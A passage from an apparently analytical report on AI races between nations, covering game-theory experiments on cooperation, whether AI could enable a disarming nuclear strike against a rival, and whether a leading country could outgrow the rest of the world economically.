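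The greater danger is that only the leader recognises the last period. Salmi's players hold back until their own deadline, then exploit a rival that did not see the end coming. In her model the rival loses one round, which hardly matters in a long game. If the surprise brought permanent defeat, the rival would have reason to worry about it from the beginning, even without knowing when it would come.

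### What people do in experiments

People cooperate far more in games with a known end than backward induction predicts, but their behavior moves closer to that prediction with experience. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous partner for every game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, but they began to defect (the equivalent of racing) in earlier rounds as they played more games.

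Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, seemed to find the opposite, since the first defection came later as players gained experience. Their experiment tested the model of Kreps and colleagues, which they found predicted behaviour well.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the disagreement by reanalysing data from five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in all, and running a new one. Beginners often switch between cooperating and defecting. With practice they learn to cooperate up to a chosen round, as long as their partner does, and to defect from then on. This removes many early defections, so cooperation can seem to grow at first. But in every experiment they examined, once a pair had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as participants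 gained experience.

The process can be very slow. In the five earlier experiments, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in shorter ones. When Embrey and colleagues simulated longer learning, noticeable cooperation survived even after a great deal of practice if the payoffs favoured it. Longer games seem to help mainly because there is more to gain from cooperation. The common explanation is that people can't reason back through many rounds, but when the researchers changed the length of the game and kept the value of cooperating the same, about as many people cooperated in the first round.

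Two governments will probably approach an AI threshold only once, so they can't learn through practice to defect early, which favours restraint. But their advisers can learn backward induction from a textbook, which most participants in these experiments had no reason to do.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with random endings to games with fixed ones. In the random games, each round had a one-half or three-quarters chance of being followed by another. In the fixed games, players knew there would be exactly two or four rounds, the average lengths of the random games. People cooperated more when the ending was random, and more still when the random game was more likely to continue.

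Normann and Wallace (2012) found a weaker effect in *The Impact of the Termination Rule on Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Experiment*. Their games lasted at least 22 rounds. Some players knew which round would be the last, some were told nothing about it, and others faced a random ending with either a low or a high chance of continuing. Average cooperation did not differ significantly between these groups, although the rule did affect play near the end. Dal Bó's players had met many partners and could learn how an ending affects play, whereas these players had only one long game. A government facing its first AI race is more like Normann and Wallace's players, so the ending rule may affect its behaviour less than the theory implies.

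In another experiment, Bruttel and her co-authors let players decline to learn how long the game would last. Among pairs who didn't know the length, cooperation avoided its usual collapse at the end but declined faster in the middle, especially when players were unaware that their partner had also declined to learn it.

Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, compared how the same people acted when more rounds were to come and when none were. They found that most cooperation was strategic rather than motivated by kindness. Most participants would stop cooperating if they knew no rounds remained, so the worry about a last period is reasonable if leaders ever become sure that they have reached one.

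### An experiment framed as an AI race

The experiment closest to the subject is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026). They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round both chose between safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, while the points from all the rounds added up to roughly 10 or 20. The winner also risked a setback that wiped out its earnings. This risk grew with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

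The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 64 per cent in the group facing a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later. A person's taste for gambling didn't predict unsafe choices either.

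The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis. The opponent's last move predicted unsafe choices better than falling behind did. For someone who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression controlled for a player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. After a player's own unsafe move, a lead was instead estimated to raise the odds. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, both the opponent's move and the lead narrowly missed significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Participants did respond to each other, but the title's claim is stronger than the data support.

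We can't tell from the experiment whether a prize or an uncertain ending undermines restraint, because every pair had the same prize and the same ending rule. Its round payoffs also differ from those of a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies get 2 points each in a round if both play unsafe but only 1 each if both play safe, so in any single round they do better together by racing. Only the risk of a setback can make mutual restraint worthwhile. Over a whole race, two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each, while two that never do can expect about 61 in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. The 10 per cent group therefore hardly faced a dilemma. The setback also threatened only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides.

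### Language models, and the distance to real governments

Language models differ even more than people do in how they play the last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games that included some with a known end after ten rounds. In those games, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested models in games with random endings and the 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs used in this report. They found that Google's models adapted better than OpenAI's more trusting ones when the game was likely to end sooner.

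Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the AI race game of Fernández Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Some models may not have understood the game. A small model that Pham and colleagues checked separately recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

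Students, online participants and language models are all weak stand-ins for governments. The people in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5 and could not lose anything they already owned. They decided alone within two minutes, while a government's choice passes through ministries, intelligence services and leaders who may want different things. Participants also knew the payoffs and saw every move their rival made. Governments have to guess at both, and could lose a war if they guess wrong. Language models have nothing to lose, and their behaviour changes from one version to the next. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 per cent to under 2 per cent over a few generations, so a result for one model is weak evidence even about its successor.

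## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

If the loser of an AI race can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, the winner's lead is not decisive in Bostrom's sense. The most direct way to remove that threat would be a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Strategists call such an attack a "splendid first strike" if it leaves the rival no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

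To disarm its rival, an attacker would have to do the following almost simultaneously: find the rival's silos, mobile launchers and submarines, destroy them before they fire, cut or confuse the links that carry launch orders, and intercept any remaining missiles. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has prevented this more than physics has, and that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. But Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the non-profit 80,000 Hours that they expect defenders to keep enough ways to make an attacker doubt that a strike would succeed. They added that very fast AI progress could change their answer.

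### The weapons an attacker would have to reach

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date, give these estimates for the beginning of 2026:

| | Deployed strategic warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,670 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
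| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

Deployed strategic warheads sit on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. The stockpile also includes warheads that the armed forces hold in storage.

An attacker has to worry more about launchers than warheads, because a single missed submarine can carry many warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 475 Chinese launchers for intercontinental missiles, including 343 silos and 132 mobile launchers. China also has six missile submarines that can carry twelve missiles each.

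Many of these launchers hold no armed missile in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that China stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers. They also cite a 2025 American assessment that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. China would therefore have far fewer weapons ready in a surprise peacetime attack than in a crisis, after it had armed its missiles and sent its trucks out of their garrisons. Russia and the United States are less exposed to surprise because they own nearly all of the world's roughly 2,100 warheads on high alert.

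### Finding silos, trucks and submarines

Silos don't move and their positions are known, so AI adds little to the search, but the attacker still needs a near-direct hit on each one. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better accuracy and better sensors had made nuclear forces much easier to target than they were in the Cold War. Drawing on their work, Pimpale expects the average miss to shrink to a few metres, which would let an attacker use small warheads with little fallout. He estimates that such a strike would kill tens of thousands of people, where older weapons would have killed millions. If he is right, better guidance would weaken the moral barrier to a strike as well as the practical one. The defender's simplest answer is to dig more silos than it has missiles, because an attacker that can't tell which silos are loaded has to fire at all of them.

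Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. Crews can park them under bridges, under netting or in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. Finding them means searching through a huge amount of data, which suits AI. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives an adversary plenty of images to train a recognition system on. Radar satellites, which can see through cloud and darkness, would help if an attacker had enough of them. The area where a moving truck might be grows with the square of the time since it was last seen, so an attacker that halves the gap between sightings has a quarter of the ground to search.

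The defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over stretches of road, building dummy trucks, driving the real ones faster and, in a crisis, blinding some of the satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. But these measures have to work against AI that is searching for them, and the attacker can improve its methods too.

Submarines are the hardest to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and engineers design modern submarines to be quieter than the sea around them. Nuclear submarines can have such trouble hearing each other that they sometimes collide. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can pick up a submarine's wake in some conditions. Pimpale would also use satellites that measure depth with pulses of light and can detect a submarine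 down to about 200 metres in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would glimpse submarines only occasionally, and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines.

The drones are a weak point in his plan. Most current drones can't operate for long or communicate secretly over long distances, and the attacker would need enormous numbers of them. Russian and Chinese submarines mostly stay near home, where their own navies could destroy or jam the drones. A defender can also play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites work by the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next twenty years.

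Cold War history partly supports both sides. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which shows that a defender can fall behind for years. According to Pimpale, the Americans could follow almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and many in the United States believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says the advantage was never great enough for a splendid first strike.

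### Destroying them before they fire

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. That may be long enough for the defender to launch on warning, firing its own missiles once satellites and radar detect an attack. To prevent this, the attacker needs weapons that arrive sooner or some way to delay the decision. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale judges that preventing a launch on warning is the part of the attack that depends least on AI, because the weapons that arrive soonest already exist.

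China is building an early-warning system, and Russia announced in 2024 that it might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable news of a massive launch. A government that launches on warning makes its silos harder to destroy, but it may also start a war by mistake. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, took a call in the middle of the night about hundreds of incoming missiles. A minute before he planned to telephone President Carter, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. Because of this risk, Pimpale suspects that even governments that allow launch on warning would wait for at least one explosion before a full response. If so, the attacker has more time than official policies suggest, and the defender depends more on what can survive an attack.

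### Cutting the command links

An attacker could also try to stop anyone from ordering the use of the weapons, rather than destroy the weapons themselves. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some of the world's command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI might help locate mobile command posts or break into the computers that process warnings and transmit orders.

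Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear weapons run on old technology and have no network connection, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable. A government worried about those systems could let commanders launch on their own authority if they lost contact with the capital. British submarines already carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to make retaliation possible after its leaders' deaths. In Pimpale's account, the system passed the decision to officers in a bunker, though people often describe it as fully automatic.

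Arrangements like these make killing a rival's leaders much less useful. They also give more people the power to start a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib warn of accidental and rogue launches.

AI models can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Anthropic's model Mythos as an example. A government should therefore assume that its nuclear forces are exposed wherever they rely on ordinary networks. Attackers could get in through contractors, maintenance records or the conventional sensors that feed into warning systems. Isolating a system doesn't fully protect it, because it still needs software updates, spare parts and repair crews from outside.

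But finding a flaw is only the first step in an attack on nuclear command. The attacker would face staff who watch for intruders and can rebuild what they lose. It would have to get into several separate systems, some of which may not be digital, stay hidden for months, and then make them all fail within the same few minutes. A defender that found the intrusion early might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The defender can also use AI to find and repair its weaknesses first.

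Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He thinks the flaws AI finds would be more useful for causing confusion and delay. That might give the attacker time to destroy more launchers, but a submarine could still retaliate if its captain already has orders for what to do when contact is lost.

### Intercepting what is left

With missile defence, an attacker may not have to destroy every enemy missile in a first strike, because it could intercept the survivors. By Pimpale's count, the United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit. If five missiles with one warhead each survived a first strike, the United States would have a better than 99 per cent chance of stopping all five, assuming it could fire all 44 interceptors and each succeeded or failed independently. If each missile also released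 nine decoys indistinguishable from the warhead, there would be 50 objects to hit with 44 interceptors, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would fall below 3 per cent.

AI might improve these odds by telling decoys from warheads more reliably, but it would need good data on the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide or falsify that data in its missile tests. The attacker can instead buy more interceptors, but whether that works depends heavily on their cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the rival can add missiles more cheaply than the attacker can stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles stayed at $1 million, the defence would have the advantage.

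That example depends on a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller one. He looked at the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and delivering their products. If AI made research and administration free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. For costs to fall to a tenth, as he forecasts for the mid-2030s, AI would also have to make parts and manufacturing much cheaper. He gives some reason to expect this. A device that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But even a tenfold fall would only bring the price of his interceptor down to that of the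 missile.

Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release any decoys. But satellites keep moving, so only a small share are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale's plan calls for about 100,000. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop every nuclear weapon, because a state could still send one by torpedo or smuggle one in beforehand. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that it says can cross thousands of miles of ocean.

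The actual American programme is far from this. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a shield, later named Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those from Russia and China. But in September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would first defend against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by rogue states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects existing systems. The second, due by 2035, relies on new technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that everything in the executive order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty.

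The orbital part of Golden Dome is at an early stage. It could need thousands of interceptors in space, and no such constellation exists (Scoles 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve contractors passed a first round of ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Funding is also uncertain. In November, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that a draft Senate bill cut a $17 billion request for the programme. The programme's deputy director said that week that work was continuing on money already committed (DefenseScoop 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

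A missile defence that couldn't stop a full Chinese attack might still stop the missiles China had left after an American first strike. China can't rely on assurances that the system is meant for North Korea, since the same interceptors could be used against Chinese missiles.

### One hundred launchers

Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers, somewhat fewer than China has for its mobile intercontinental missiles, and each attack succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

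| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If an attacker must destroy 100 weapons, improving its success rate against each from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of destroying them all from almost nothing to more than one in three. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, it needs a success rate of 99.99 per cent against each.

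An attacker can raise the success rate by aiming two weapons at every target. If each weapon has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, two have a 99.75 per cent chance, and the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.6 per cent to 78 per cent. The second weapon helps if the first fails because of a faulty engine, but not if the launcher is somewhere else, because both weapons are then aimed at the same wrong place.

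Failures with a shared cause change the calculation more than any improvement in the average destruction rate. Suppose that an attacker targets 100 launchers. Its tracking system works with 90 per cent probability, and each launcher then has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed. With 10 per cent probability the defender has found a way to fool the system, and each launcher's chance of being destroyed drops to 80 per cent. On average about two launchers survive. If failures were independent, that average would mean only a 12 per cent chance of destroying every launcher. With the shared cause, the chance is 81 per cent, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that about 20 launchers survive and can fire back.

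Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely than the average suggests and makes failure much worse. A leader who knows only the average can't tell which of these situations applies. The important number is the 10 per cent chance that the whole method has a flaw, and the attacker has no good way to measure it.

An attacker could measure the chance of a shared flaw only by testing the whole attack. It can practise tracking its own submarines, hit dummy silos and follow the rival's trucks in peacetime, and AI would make its simulations better. But the rival can save its best decoys and hiding places for a war, so the attacker has to guess at them in its simulations. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a shared flaw is below 10 per cent, the attacker would need 29 successful rehearsals in a row, each against a rival doing its best to hide. For a limit of 1 per cent, it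 would need about 300. It can't hold even one such rehearsal, and testing the cyber part on the rival's real command network could look like the start of a war.

### How much retaliation is too much

The arithmetic rests on the assumption that an attack fails if even one launcher survives. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about whether partial success matters. Most academic strategists hold that a nuclear power deters attack as long as it can destroy a few cities, so it hardly matters whether the attacker can eliminate 50 or 90 per cent of its weapons. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

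An attacker that accepts some damage can use less reliable technology. If it tolerates up to two surviving launchers out of 100, a 99 per cent success rate against each launcher gives it a 92 per cent chance of an acceptable result, compared with a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. At a 95 per cent success rate, the chance of leaving no more than two is still only about 12 per cent. Missile defence could then intercept some of the missiles fired by the surviving launchers.

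Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued in 2016 that the United States should give up trying to limit damage from China's nuclear forces, because they thought the attempt would bring little protection and raise the risk that a crisis turned nuclear. Their argument is strongest if China can keep adding weapons as cheaply as the United States can counter them, but Pimpale expects that AI will end that condition.

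In 2020, Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist, gave some support to the view that nuclear forces are vulnerable. He modelled hypothetical American strikes on the small Chinese forces of 2000 and 2010 and concluded that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. In his account, China was protected by American uncertainty about whether a strike would destroy every weapon. A rival can thus deter an attack with a force that might not survive it, as long as the attacker can't be sure. AI that made the attacker confident of success would weaken this kind of deterrent, even if the rival's weapons were all still intact.

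### Whether the defender can keep up

China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, before anyone knows whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) uses Chinese-language sources to trace the arsenal's growth from about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States, to about 620 today. China has also built about 320 silos for solid-fuelled missiles since 2020. The US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Some American officials think China wants parity or a force that could coerce its neighbours. Zhang thinks its main motive is fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could prevent it from retaliating, and expects the size of the build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds.

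If he is right, China has shown that it will spend money to keep its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Pimpale replies that the defender eventually loses such a contest. Each new silo may cost the defender more than the leader spends on the weapons to destroy it, and the leader's better AI lets it respond to each countermeasure sooner. He estimates that an attacker would be able to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

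Winter-Levy proposes comparing how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast a threatened state adapts. If the advantage develops faster, even briefly, the threatened state is vulnerable until it catches up. On present evidence the defender looks faster, at least where the attacker has to build things. Pimpale's plan requires new fleets of satellites, tens of thousands of interceptors and many underwater drones, most of which a rival would notice in advance. China could deploy many dummy trucks in two to five years.

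Beijing would find a software advance harder to detect than a new satellite. If AI suddenly made better use of the images and signals that the United States already collects, Chinese mobile launchers might become easier to find. Winter-Levy admits that such a breakthrough could open a wider window for attack. But he still expects armed forces to take much longer to be ready than the technology, because they would have to test it, rewrite their plans and prepare thousands of steps in secret.

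The balance also depends on who the rival is. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats a nuclear arsenal as a way to gain time, which helps only a country that can use it to develop its own AI. It therefore rates China, with about 620 warheads and a strong AI industry, as safer in the long run than Russia, which has a stockpile seven times as large but little ability to compete in AI. It ranks smaller nuclear powers as the weakest. This ranking is speculative, but it also follows from Pimpale's premises, because his argument requires a large gap in AI and China is the rival least likely to fall far behind.

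For now, the argument that a rival's nuclear forces would survive is stronger than the argument that AI could disarm them. Survival relies on weapons and countermeasures that already exist, while disarming the rival would require a large and lasting AI lead, a steep fall in costs that has not yet happened, and the completion of several huge construction projects before the rival can respond. A sudden jump in AI capability could still change this, and it might first appear as better tracking of the rival's forces, known only to the leader's government.

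### Having the capability and believing in it

A leader can be wrong in either direction about whether a disarming capability exists. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to trust the system, and then whether to risk American cities by acting on its output. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union after 1945, although an attack then would have risked far less.

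AI could also make leaders more confident than they should be. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), an American lieutenant general, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under time pressure and stress. AI may shape an intelligence report long before the report reaches the president, who may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan adds that no current model or simulation captures how the whole command system would behave in a real crisis.

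With the same weapons, a leader's decision to attack can depend on how likely the leader believes success to be. Suppose that a leader considers retaliation nine times as bad as complete success would be good. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of complete success is above 90 per cent. In the earlier example, a leader briefed only on the 99.9 per cent success rate would put that chance at 90.5 per cent, just high enough to attack. A leader who also allowed for the 10 per cent chance of a flaw in the tracking would put it at 81 per cent and hold back.

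Restraint therefore depends on what leaders believe about their weapons as well as on what the weapons can do. The Chinese government can't tell which estimate an American president accepts, so it has reason to build enough weapons to deter a president who accepts the more confident one.

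## Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

A country might also gain a permanent lead without attacking anyone, by growing until every rival's economy was tiny compared with its own. Tom Davidson argues for this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

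### Why a short lead could become a large one

In recent history, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate and one is six months behind, the ratio of the leader's output to the other's stays the same however long the growth lasts. That ratio is about 1.01 if output doubles every 30 years and 1.41 if it doubles every year.

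AGI could instead speed up growth. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, building more of them would add labour, which would produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to keep raising the growth rate, although he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

He illustrates the effect with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. In suitable units, output equals 1 divided by the time left until the equation gives infinite output. Suppose a follower is on the same path but six months behind, the lag Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models an agreement to pause AI.

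| Time left for the leader | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 year | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.01 year | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The follower's output almost triples over this period, while the leader's rises a hundredfold, because the leader is always six months ahead and growth keeps accelerating.

No real economy reaches the limit, so the final ratio of the leader's output to the follower's depends on how fast growth becomes before something holds it back. If output ends up doubling every three months, a follower six months behind is two doublings behind, and the ratio is 4. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 64. Davidson says that one country could dominate even if output doubled only every couple of years, but his example starts with an economy 50 per cent larger than its rival's. At 3 per cent annual growth, that is a lead of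 14 years, or seven doublings at one every two years, which makes the leader 128 times as large. A six-month lead would produce the same ratio only if output doubled every 26 days. Davidson thinks that an economy at the limits of technology might double in weeks, but he has estimated that soon after AGI, physical capital such as machines and factories would take about a year to double.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth would speed up like this only if two feedback loops overcame the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find. Advances in each field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite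 output.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because frictions usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches the limit. If the two economies face the same ceiling, the follower catches up after the leader levels off, and the ratio between them returns to 1. Growth that speeds up for a while therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use that time to take something its rival could not get back.

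### Space, trade and copying

Davidson's second argument is about resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output might claim 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and keep it after its rivals' technology had caught up. But a country with 60 per cent of output might claim only 60 per cent, unless the first to arrive could shut others out. Space might therefore only preserve an advantage the leader already had, and even that assumes the leader could still defend its claims once others had equally good spacecraft.

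Trade makes it harder for a country to get far enough ahead. If countries trade freely, their growth rate depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the rest would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest after cutting itself off. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and multiplying American output by eight relative to everyone else's would bring its share to about 72 per cent. The comparison is weak, because Britain went from 1 per cent to 8 and never came close to half. America and its allies together already produce slightly more than half of world output.

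A bloc that outgrew the others would also set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome the problem, and that a single country wouldn't face it, because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. A leader has to discover new technology, while a follower can buy a product and take it apart, train its own models on the leader's outputs, or learn from an announcement. AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the leading country. An American system might tell German workers how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government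 would have to ban sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips.

Critics think the effect of copying is overestimated, because leaks may not speed up when the leader does. The idea goes back to Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which discusses rival AI projects rather than countries. People would still gossip, change jobs and spy at a human pace even if research went 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo also points out that a leading project doesn't have to innovate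 faster than the rest of the world combined to stay ahead. If every project can use all published discoveries, the one with the most unpublished discoveries is ahead, and it stays ahead as long as it adds to them fastest.

He judged that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the last 300 years. If progress were 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be equivalent, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. He compared a six-month lead to one of 15 to 150 years, but multiplying six months by 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

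Those who expect copying to keep up with invention answer that AI would speed up copying too. An engineer with a finished product to study has more information than its inventor had, so if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should do about the same for copying. The critics accept this only if the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Even a follower three months behind might take a month or two to copy a machine, and the leader would probably have replaced it by then. A follower six months behind would be slower still. Followers would also have fewer people to bribe or recruit once AI systems did the leader's secret research.

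The disagreement is about whether rapid software progress ends before rapid industrial growth begins. If software progress slows first, the follower can obtain comparable AI before most of the new factories are built. If the two overlap, the leader may have most of the world's useful machinery before the follower's AI catches up. Britain's experience suggests the follower could catch up, since its laws against exporting early industrial technology failed when spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and skills. But Kokotajlo notes that one AI project is much easier to keep secret than a whole economy.

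### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for RAND, models copying and growth together. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter, whether or not the leader controls the follower or wants to.

The model compares two blocs and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, in how widely they use AI, and in the hardware available to run it. When investment is slow to respond, it also tracks the gap in other capital. These gaps determine the difference in income per person. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades, and the model shows whether the gaps close or widen afterwards. There are four cases:

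| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment responds quickly** | Better technology and wider use reinforce each other | The lead grows if extra income buys hardware fast enough |
| **Investment responds slowly** | The same loop decides the outcome, but incomes diverge later | Income, hardware, use and technology reinforce each other gradually |

When hardware is plentiful, wider use of AI gives the leader experience that improves its technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Copying and saturated markets work against this loop. As long as a technology gap would shrink if left alone, the lead widens when

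β × ρ > λx × λz.

Here β is how strongly use affects technology, and ρ is how strongly technology affects use. On its own, the gap in technology would close at rate λx and the gap in use at rate λz.

Suppose copying alone would close both gaps at a rate of 0.2 a year, halving them in about three and a half years. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the gaps eventually shrink at a rate of 0.1 a year. If both are 0.3, the gaps grow at a rate of 0.1 a year. Because the model measures gaps in logarithms, the ratio between the two incomes then grows faster and faster. A fivefold income lead would become about 5.9-fold after one year and a hundredfold after ten and a half.

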